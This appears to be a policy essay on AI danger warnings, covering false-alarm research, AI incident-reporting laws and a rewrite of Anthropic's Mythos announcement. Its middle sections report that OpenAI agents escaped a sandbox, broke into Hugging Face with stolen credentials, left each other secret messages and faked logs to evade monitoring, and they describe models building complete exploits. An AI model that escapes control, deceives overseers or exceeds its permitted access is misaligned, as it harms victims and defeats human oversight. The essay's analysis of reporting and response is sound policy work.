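| Net benefit if each response costs 2 | 7,830 | 6,662 |
| Net benefit if each response costs 20 | −2,700 | 3,620 |

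The stricter test looks more accurate to anyone who receives its alarms, but it misses 20 additional dangerous systems, so it does worse when responding to an alarm requires few resources.

A sender rarely knows how much each response would burden the recipient. It should therefore warn if the probability could be above the cutoff for the least burdensome useful response, and give the probability so that the recipient can consider more burdensome ones. Grabo similarly argues in *Warning Intelligence* that if analysts in early December 1941 had judged that there was even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet.

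Grabo rejects the idea that analysts should always report the worst case, because analysts who did so would lose all credibility. The cost-loss rule can be abused in the same way. If a sender claims a large enough possible loss, even a tiny probability will justify almost any response, so the sender needs evidence for both the probability and the loss.

The basic rule also ignores any effect of a false alarm on later warnings. If each false alarm does future damage *F*, the cutoff becomes (*C* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*). With the cheap response and an *F* of 5, the cutoff rises from 2% to about 7%. A 15% alarm would still be worth acting on until *F* reached about 16, eight times the cost of the response.

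### Whether people ignore later warnings

Much of the evidence on how large this damage is comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turned out to be false. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. The paper concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

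Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within a few weeks of 17 weather events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves, and the odds fell by about 2% for each extra percentage point. Yet about 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and these ratings did not predict whether they protected themselves. It is hard to see how false alarms that people hadn't noticed could change their behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues advise caution about the result. The survey's response rate was only 11%.

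*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect in an online survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them.

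These answers about future behaviour may be too optimistic. The study also could not easily detect an effect, because almost everyone lived with frequent false alarms. The average county false-alarm ratio was about 87%, and for roughly 30% of participants, every tornado warning in their county had been false. An increase in the ratio from 80% to 100% may matter less than one from 20% to 40%.

Research on floods in Japan is also mixed. *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. The study covered 127 municipalities but had false-alarm ratios only for their four prefectures, so other differences among the prefectures could explain the result. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed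 997 residents of the Kyushu region and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found.

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from regional differences. The magazine Nautilus describes one in which participants spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. They spent less when forecasts gave frequent false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. They spent more when forecasts often missed extreme seasons, because they stopped trusting predictions of safety.

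These studies suggest that false alarms probably do some damage, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. A sender should take that damage into account without letting it rule out every uncertain warning. However, the studies all looked at members of the public or volunteers, and people who read alerts for a living may react differently.

### Too many alerts, or too many wrong ones

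Intensive care nurses hear alarms from patient monitors throughout a shift. Nautilus reports that repeated false alarms can make nurses less responsive, which is called alarm fatigue, and that this can raise the risk of accidents and deaths. Lim and colleagues found that the number of tornado warnings made no difference, but the counties they studied averaged only about 13 warnings in five years. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about people who receive alarms far more often, such as nurses or a security analyst who might get 13 alerts in a morning.

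People can also stop responding to alerts even when every alert is correct. US authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to mobile phones in the alert system's first decade, for emergencies ranging from missing children to severe weather. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that someone who gets too many missing-person alerts may turn alerts off and then miss one about a deadly tornado.

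Too many reports and too many false reports need different remedies. If a hospital's security team can check 20 reports a day and receives 60 correct ones, it will leave 40 unread, and a more accurate test will not help. The senders need to combine reports or send some elsewhere. If the team receives 20 reports and 17 are wrong, it can read them all but will waste most of its time. It needs better evidence from the senders, or a quick first check that removes most of the false reports. A team that complains only of "alert fatigue" could have either problem, so it should count the reports it never opened and the ones it opened and found to be wrong.

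### Real dangers that look like false alarms

Some warnings seem false even though the danger is real. Grabo's main example is from the early months of the Second World War, when Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Several warnings were correct when issued, including some that the deputy head of German military intelligence passed to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. As each date passed without an attack, people became less willing to believe the next warning. France and the Netherlands failed to alert their forces for the attack on 10 May 1940.

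This is another reason to state the danger separately from its date, as Grabo advises. If Hitler changes the date, the warning "Germany will attack on Sunday" becomes false, but "Germany is ready to attack and has set a date" is still true.

An attack may also fail to happen because the warning worked, and Grabo notes that such successes often go unnoticed, even inside government. If the hospitals patch their servers and no criminals break in, the finance director may reasonably question whether the patching was worth the money.

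The hospitals can partly check whether the warning was correct if they prepare before patching. They could copy one unpatched server onto an isolated network with no patient data and let testers use the model to attack it. If the model breaks into the unpatched copy but not a patched one, the weakness was real and the patch removed it. The test cannot show that criminals would have attacked, but it prevents people from recording the warning as a false alarm merely because nothing happened.

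### The GPT-2 warning and the Mythos warning

Critics of the AI industry have used an old warning in this way. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but released only a much smaller version. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" (quoted in Shibuya 2022, *GPT-2*). It later released the full model.

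After Anthropic released a public version of Mythos in June 2026, Marcus cited the GPT-2 episode in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as a reason to dismiss Anthropic's warning about the new model. Marcus pointed out that some of the people behind the 2019 GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic, described their method as "Scare, hype, release", and noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning.

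The GPT-2 warning is hard to call false. OpenAI said that people might misuse the model, which is a weaker claim than the popular summary that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release". The statement Shibuya quotes gave no probability, date or scale of harm, so there is no clear prediction to check. The later release shows that OpenAI became willing to accept the risk, not that the risk was absent. The lack of a disaster afterwards does count against the popular version. The warning is best described as a precaution that nobody has shown to be necessary or unnecessary. OpenAI could have avoided much of the later dispute by stating which misuse it feared and what evidence would lead it to release the full model.

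The case against the Mythos warning was weaker. Marcus argued that the world had not ended and that Anthropic was now selling the model. But Anthropic had warned about hacking, and it had added safeguards before the public release. A company that had found a real danger and reduced it would also have added safeguards and then sold the model.

Later evidence also supported the warning about Mythos's abilities. Defenders used the model to find thousands of vulnerabilities, and a later version, Mythos 5, attacked real targets in the UK government's hacking exercise.

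Marcus's point about money is fair, and Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, describes a similar view, that the company raising false alarms is also selling shares. A financial interest is a good reason to check a company's evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus made the more useful objection that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos could. Testers can check that claim by giving both kinds of model the same tasks.

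In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) uses a broader version of the argument to attack recent warnings of human extinction. Jones lists earlier alarms about jobs and loss of control, says that none has come true, and adds failed promises such as Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years. A failed promise about spam is very weak evidence about whether a warning is true. One of the warnings Jones attacks also concerns the next ten years, so it cannot have failed yet.

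### Which remedies are worth using

Graded response levels let a sender report an uncertain danger without demanding an emergency response. They work only if senders do not raise every warning a level to get attention. Recipients may also misread the absence of a warning. Kotani and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment that compared frequent evacuation advice with advice that avoided false alarms. Frequent advice increased evacuations at first, but the benefit faded, and participants became less likely to leave when no advice came. A sender who warns often should therefore explain what the absence of a warning means.

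The cost-loss rule most strongly supports first steps that are reversible and cause little disruption, because they lower the probability needed to act. The disruption can still add up. The water company loses little if it blocks remote logins for four hours once a year, but it loses 208 hours a year if it does so every week. The company should set a yearly limit on these blocks and review the reports it receives when it reaches that limit, so that staff don't quietly begin to ignore the reports.

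Combining duplicates reduces the number of alerts and prevents what Grabo calls "false confirmation", in which several apparently independent reports come from the same source. If three agencies forward the same test result to a hospital, the hospital still has only one alarm, with a 15% chance of being true. Whoever combines the reports should keep the original evidence and the senders' names, in case a sender has added something new.

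Explaining a false alarm may limit the damage to trust. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism. Trainor and colleagues found that 41% of their interviewees defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35% defined it as an unjustified warning and a few called such warnings lies. The National Weather Service had no procedure for telling the public that a warning had been false or why. Watanabe and colleagues found that believing false alarms were common had less effect on evacuation among people who felt pleased or relieved after one. They suggest presenting false alarms as practice, which is sensible, but their survey did not test whether an explanation changes how people feel.

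The explanation also has to be true and prompt. In 2018, a Hawaii agency sent phones a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. Some residents said they would be better prepared next time, but at least one said he could never trust the agency again. An explanation could not have made up for the faulty dam siren in Carnation, Washington, which gave eight false alarms in four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and that nobody else came.

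Recording outcomes would show whether a sender's warnings are usually right, as long as the record has a category for "unknown". Say an organisation sends 20 warnings and later confirms the danger in 3, finds no danger in 9, and cannot tell in the other 8. The share of true warnings is somewhere between 15% and 55%. If the organisation counted the unknown cases as false, it would report 15% and might wrongly raise its threshold for warning. The record should also include the probability the sender gave at the time, since a warning of a 15% chance is not wrong just because the harm did not happen.

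Protecting people who acted reasonably is the hardest remedy to put into practice. In an essay in The Cipher Brief, a former US intelligence officer explains that officials wait because acting on a warning that does not come true has visible, personal consequences for them, whereas many people share the blame for ignoring one that does. The former officer asks senior leaders to defend subordinates who acted prudently on sound intelligence.

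If 15% of alarms are true, about 85 of every 100 justified responses will turn out to have been unnecessary. A manager who punishes staff for those 85 will teach them to wait. Reviewers should instead consider what the person knew, how much disruption and expense the response caused, and whether a quick check was available. An engineer who shut down a waterworks without making a two-minute phone call that would have exposed a hoax should get less protection than one who had no time to call.

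Employees who send warnings need protection too, but even with it, the people in charge may have other reasons to ignore their warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who told top executives that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The quoted passage mentions no earlier false alarms, so a better record of accurate warnings might not have helped these employees.

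## Sending the warning to those who can act

The two OpenAI employees at least knew whom to tell. A developer whose agent has broken into another company's network may have to notify that company, the police and regulators on two continents, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. A developer that does only what the law requires may never contact the people who could limit the damage.

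### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under its reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the developer of a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports, but Cal OES is only required to review developers' reports.

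New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines that run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

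The EU code asks for more of what a responder needs than SB 53 does.

| What a responder needs | Report under SB 53 | First report under the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A "short and plain statement" of the incident | The chain of events that led to it |
| Affected assets | Nothing specific | The harm, and the victim or affected group |
| Timescale | The date of the incident | Start and end dates, or the best estimates |
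| Confidence | The reasons the incident qualifies | The available material on the model's involvement |
| Other contents | Whether the incident involved internal use of the model | The model, the developer's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities |

Neither covers when further harm could occur or how long a response would take. A developer could fill in California's form correctly and still leave officials unsure whether the attack was over, so the developer should add a sentence about whether it is.

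Fifteen days is also slow for a danger that others could exploit. According to figures from the security company Mandiant, the average time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attacks that used it fell from roughly two months in 2018 to roughly five days in 2023. Kyla Guru of Anthropic cited these figures at a hearing in August, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A report on day 15 is more useful for studying an incident than for stopping one. All these deadlines start at or after discovery, so they don't address slow detection like that seen in Philadelphia.

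These rules cover incidents, but California has a separate channel for dangers that have not yet caused one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A quarterly summary could help officials prepare, but it could arrive weeks after a worrying test result.

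### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement explains which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

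- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

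Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on that scale at Hugging Face, so the first three don't apply, even though the agents had plainly escaped OpenAI's control. Lawmakers chose this limit while considering the bill, narrowing some categories "to those that actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis.

The deception category is harder to rule out. METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

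The deception must also show "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a condition that Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) quotes from the law. There is a reasonable case that it did, because hundreds of agents had secretly cooperated to attack an outside company. Snow testified on 10 August, before METR published its findings late that month, but Cal OES had not changed its position when Mission Local asked in September.

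The EU code can apply even when no one is hurt. The agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, which fits the code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). The company also told law enforcement and disclosed the break-in publicly. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company wanted the state to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed.

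California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so the need for actual harm weakens it too. Suppose an agent is logged in to the invented water company's account and could change the chlorine dose but hasn't done so. Read literally, SB 53 may not require the developer to tell anyone until a customer is injured, unless the agent has also deceived the developer. The developer should still call the water company without waiting for an injury.

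### Near-misses, investigations and safe harbours

GovAI makes seven proposals for closing such gaps. Developers would have to report near-misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. Developers would need more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules would specify which data they must preserve. Governments would pilot "safe harbours", which protect a company from some legal consequences of reporting early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons across the industry.

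The first two proposals would have covered the break-in and probably the earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents used shared infrastructure to cheat. The third addresses the limits on the outside investigation that followed. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. OpenAI could set these terms because it didn't have to let outsiders investigate. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation either.

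One objection is the burden of all this reporting. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) warn in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that unclear rules may lead companies afraid of liability to report too much and overwhelm the officials who read the reports. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins. If one in 100,000 had contained a near-miss, the company would have had about 4,800 to report. An official who spent an hour on each would need more than two years of full-time work. A workable rule might require companies to report a near-miss individually only when a single remaining safeguard prevented an incident, and to submit a monthly count of the rest.

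Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the break-in (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). SB 53 exempts developers' reports from public records requests, but it lets the Attorney General pass them to the federal government and state agencies. A company lawyer might well therefore advise against reporting a near-miss that the law does not clearly cover.

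IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours for this reason. But if a safe harbour is too broad, a careless company could avoid liability for an attack by reporting it. A narrower one would stop courts from using the report as evidence but still let victims and officials sue on evidence they found elsewhere. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because it would show whether companies report more with this protection.

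### The federal government and the victims

The White House's task force has told developers that reporting incidents to the government is "not optional", and Emil Michael is designing the reporting process. Developers have been told to report immediately, so until that process is ready, a developer should report to an official it already deals with, ask that person to confirm who is responsible for the report, and record the answer.

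A good federal process could also save developers from reporting twice. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own requirements if the federal reporting standard is equivalent or stricter.

The existing federal guidance, from NIST, NSA and CISA, is voluntary. Three of its ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

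The criticism has some force, because the guidance puts reporting last of its five stages, after the stage in which a developer checks its containment and resumes its agents' work. The agencies want developers to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, but a hurried team that followed the list in order might restart its agents before calling the victim. A developer should call the victim as soon as it knows whose system the agent has entered.

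The reporting section of SB 53 does not help victims much either, because it does not require anyone to notify an organisation attacked by a model. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no comparable public disclosure rule applies to a developer whose model did the hacking.

The federal agencies also advise developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents. This could help victims who notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did when it detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. A victim could use the channel to ask a developer to check whether one of its agents was responsible. The victim would still have to guess which developer to ask, which is a good argument for GovAI's proposal on tracing agents.

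### Proposals for a central recipient

Many warnings have no obvious recipient, especially those about a capability that nobody has used yet. AI companies already share some of this information with one another. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but finds the details of how it is used unclear. Such an agreement does not get warnings to hospitals or waterworks. Three proposals would give the US government a larger role.

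| Proposal | Who sorts the reports | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure (O'Brien and colleagues) | A coordinator inside the government | "Defender" agencies, in working groups that each have a lead agency |
| Incident regime (Apollo Research) | The developer decides what counts as an incident, and an agency decides whether it needs a wider response | The developer and the departments that the agency brings together |
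| AI threat fusion centre (Hersman) | Analysts with security clearances, from government and companies | Existing agencies and companies, though the centre could not compel them |

O'Brien and colleagues base their system on how security researchers disclose software flaws. A developer or outside researcher who finds a dangerous capability tells the coordinator privately. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to the agencies that could prepare for the danger, to give them as much time as possible before the finding becomes public. In one example, a developer finds before release that a model is good at hacking, and the government and the developer then use the same ability to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. O'Brien and colleagues also want a version of SSVC, the decision tree for software flaws, to help sort the reports.

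This suits evaluation results well, since the recipient often has weeks or months to act. It also addresses who is responsible for each danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that nobody was clearly responsible for some newer ones, such as AI systems that act autonomously or deceive their operators. The system would still depend on the lead agencies having the staff and money to act on the reports.

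Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case", a structured argument that a frontier system does not threaten national security, before deploying it. Any event that weakened a claim in this argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate containment, investigate with access to the model, and require changes to the developer's safety procedures.

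If a developer had claimed that its models could not leave a test environment, an escape would be an incident even if it harmed nobody. But a developer that made only a few vague claims would have few incidents to report, so the agency would need to review the cases in advance. The requirement also covers only deployed systems, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so there might have been no case for the break-in to weaken.

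Hersman is more concerned with secret information. Developers know how people try to misuse their models, while intelligence agencies know which groups want weapons, and neither can easily tell the other. The proposed centre would combine the two kinds of information and pass on warnings in a crisis. It would start with biological threats and hold exercises to test its procedures. Regulators and police could not use what companies shared to punish them.

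Hersman would limit the necessary clearances to US citizens, and few company employees would have them, so the people who best understand a model might be unable to attend the meeting about it. The centre's warnings would also have to reach people without clearances, which makes the unclassified versions very important.

The coordinated disclosure system seems the best general starting point, because it specifies who sorts warnings and who responds to them. But during an attack, a developer should not have to go through any of the three to reach a victim. The 2015 warning about Russian hackers went from Dutch intelligence to the NSA, then the FBI, and finally a help desk. If an agent is in the waterworks now, the developer should call the waterworks first and send the central recipient a copy.

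### Delivering the warning

CISA, the FBI and international partners published advice in 2026 on how service providers should communicate during outages. According to *Effective Communications Key to Handling Services Issues* (gHale, 2026), the advice calls for messages that are clear, timely, accurate and suited to the audience, and that do not interfere with containment or a police investigation. A developer can apply this advice to a control incident in six steps. In this example, the invented developer discovers at 2.10 a.m. that its agent is in the water company's remote operator account.

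1. **Call a named person.** The developer calls the duty engineer at 2.14, on the number the two companies agreed in advance. Without such an agreement, it should ask the switchboard for whoever can disable the account.
2. **Use a backup channel.** The engineer doesn't answer, so at 2.19 the developer calls the shift leader's mobile phone. Email would be a poor backup, because an agent inside the network might be able to read or delete it. The office telephones may fail too. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described a California city that had just shut down its technology, including its 911 systems, after a cyberattack.
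3. **Get an acknowledgement.** The shift leader calls back on the number on the developer's website to check that the caller is genuine, then repeats the danger and the first action: "Your agent can change our chlorine dose, and I'm disabling the account." An automatic reply or read receipt does not show that anyone has understood.
4. **Send a first report with the unknowns marked.** By 2.24, the shift leader has disabled the account. The developer puts what it knows in writing at 2.31, without waiting for a full investigation.
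5. **Give the time of the next update.** The developer should keep to it even if it has learned nothing new.
6. **Agree when the incident is closed.** The water company decides this, because only its staff can check the water.

The first written report might read:

> First report, 2.31 a.m. Our AI agent logged in to the remote operator account at your northern treatment works at about 1.50. You told us at 2.24 that you had disabled the account, and we have stopped the agent. We do not yet know whether it changed the chlorine dose, whether it entered any other account, or whether anyone directed it. Please keep the dose under manual control and save your access logs. We are reading the agent's logs and will call you at 3.00, even if we have found nothing.

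Each update should have a number and a time, and begin with what has changed. If the developer reports in the 3.00 update that the agent did not change the dose, it should also say how it knows, since the agent might have altered its own logs. The water company can check the developer's account against its own instruments.

The closing message should state what happened, what the developer could not find out, how long it will keep the logs, and whom to call if something new appears. The developer can reuse most of this message for regulators. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks while a serious incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. In California, a developer may amend its first report if it learns more, but does not have to. The water company should not have to depend on either rule. If the developer finds a second compromised account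 a week after closure, it should telephone the same shift leader, get another acknowledgement and reopen the incident.

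## Two real warnings examined and rewritten

The invented developer had its agent's logs and an agreed telephone number, and it noticed the problem after only 20 minutes. The companies that sent real warnings in 2026 had less to work with. In April, Anthropic warned about the hacking ability of a model it also hoped to sell. In July, OpenAI had to report a break-in its agents had finished a week earlier. A fair rewrite of either warning can use only what the company knew at the time.

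### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, was both a warning and the launch of a programme. Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company would not release the model to the public, but would let organisations that maintain important software use the model to fix flaws in it before attackers had anything similar.

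The mechanism was the strongest part of the warning. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. Maintainers had already patched the flaws described here. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details, so that it could later prove what it had found without revealing it now.

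The rest was much vaguer. The assets included banking, medical records, logistics and power grids, which covers nearly everyone. Anthropic said it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread and that defending the world's software might take years, but it gave no probability or level of confidence.

| What Anthropic said | Who could use it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers have patched the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux | Anyone who runs this software | Install the updates |
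| Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations will get the model | Those organisations | Scan and repair their own software |
| Open-source maintainers can apply for access | Maintainers | Apply |
| Anthropic will report what it has learned within 90 days | Any system owner | Look for the report by 6 July |
| Similar capabilities will spread before long | Nobody, without a date | Nothing specific |
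| The consequences could be severe | Nobody, without a probability or named systems | Nothing specific |

A hospital outside the programme could therefore install a few updates and wait for July.

### What governments and system owners did

The British government checked the claim quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) called the model a step up in a field already improving fast. Digital Today reported on 14 April that the model had succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks and was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. In May, according to Shah, a newer version completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts.

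In the United States, Anthropic had been talking to officials before the announcement. On 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to House committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Five days later, both companies were still arranging access to their models for federal agencies.

The White House then briefed AI companies on a planned executive order that would let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models before release, with developers taking part voluntarily. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, does not connect the plan to Mythos, so the plan may not have been a response to the warning. The export controls in June had a different cause. In its announcement, Anthropic had offered to help officials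 assess the risks but had not asked them for a particular decision.

Organisations inside the programme had a clear job and went on to find thousands of vulnerabilities. It is harder to tell whether anyone outside the programme changed their plans.

### Complaints about motive and access

Some people in Washington suspected that the warning was a sales pitch. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) recalls hearing that rumour from a Senate staffer in the spring, and argues that nobody can prove or refute such a claim beforehand. That is true of the predicted wave of attacks, but the model's abilities could be tested, and the AI Security Institute published its test results within about a week.

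On 29 April, the consultancy SingerLewak raised a narrower objection in *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026). Outsiders could test only some of the strongest claims, because many of the flaws were still secret while software makers fixed them. Anthropic had also said little about reported unauthorised access involving an outside vendor. System owners needed to know more about this, because a leaked model could bring the danger forward by months.

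Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, objected to developers deciding privately who gets early access to such models. They do not name Mythos, but the complaint fits Project Glasswing. No developer knows all the software that telephone networks, power systems and factories rely on, so a developer may leave out whole sectors. A company without access also can't tell whether the developer thought it unimportant or had no contacts there. The four employees want the rules to be public, including who is eligible and how access widens. Comcast was not among the named launch partners and might gain from wider access, but the point about missing sectors is sound. In October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply.

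The April announcement emphasised how many flaws the model had found. Its benchmark result was similarly abstract, at 83.1% on a test called CyberGym against 66.6% for the previous model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In May, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main concern during internal testing had been the model's ability to build complete attacks from the flaws it found. That ability matters more to a hospital than the number of flaws, because an attacker needs less skill and less time.

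### The Mythos warning rewritten

This version is for the system owners who were left with the least to do.

> Reconstruction: warning from Anthropic, 7 April 2026
>
> To: heads of security at hospitals, utilities and telephone companies outside Project Glasswing
>
> Decision: By 30 April, will you put someone in charge of installing critical security updates faster?
>
> Mechanism: Our unreleased model finds unknown software flaws and combines them into complete attacks, with almost no human help. With a similar model, criminals would need much less skill to break in.
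>
> Assets: Machines running any major operating system or browser, with those that face the internet first.
>
> Time: Others could have similar models between October 2026 and October 2027, or sooner if someone steals ours.
>
> Likelihood: Others are very likely (80–95%) to have similar models by October 2027. We cannot estimate the chance of an attack on you.
>
> Confidence: High for the model's abilities, because maintainers have patched flaws it found. Low for the dates. We sell access to this model, and independent testers have not yet published results.
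>
> Response level: Plan.
>
> Next update: 2 June, even if nothing has changed.

The rewrite replaces "we need to act now", addressed to the whole software industry, with a request to one group for one decision by a set date. It also describes complete attacks instead of counting flaws. Anthropic could have done this in April, because the concern came from testing before the announcement. "Machines that face the internet" is still broad, but a security team can list them.

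The dates rest on weak evidence. Yaabot, a technology website, attributes to Anthropic an estimate that other laboratories would have comparable capabilities within 6 to 18 months. The announcement doesn't contain this estimate, and the rewrite assumes that Anthropic had already made it. The estimate was also too long. GLM-5.3 arrived in August, so a hospital that aimed to be ready in October would have been about two months late. Updates every eight weeks would have given Anthropic two chances to move the dates earlier, in June and at the end of July. The original promised only a report within 90 days.

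Anthropic never published a probability either. "Very likely" is an interpretation of its unqualified statement that such capabilities would soon spread, and only the company could have supplied its real estimate. The rewrite states likelihood and confidence separately because the evidence for what the model could do was much better than the evidence for when others would catch up. It also discloses Anthropic's financial interest, since the company gave participants up to $100 million in free use but planned to charge them after that.

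The level is "Plan" because the path is complete, the harm would be serious and the recipients seem to have about six months. Anthropic could not know how long each hospital would need to patch. A hospital that needs eight months should treat the warning as "Respond now" and start with its most exposed machines.

### Limits on what Anthropic could have achieved

No wording would have given Anthropic authority over a hospital or given the hospital more staff. If two people maintain all its computers, the head of security may accept the warning in full and still be unable to install updates faster. A government could have paid for help or set a deadline, so it needed a separate warning asking it to do one of these.

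Anthropic also had to keep the unpatched flaws secret. A hospital could not learn which of its programs was affected until the maker had a fix, and then criminals could start studying the fix too. Wider access to the model would have helped more owners look for flaws in their own systems, but each additional organisation with access might have caused a leak. Public rules like those the Comcast employees propose would make the choice of who gets access fairer, but they would not remove that risk.

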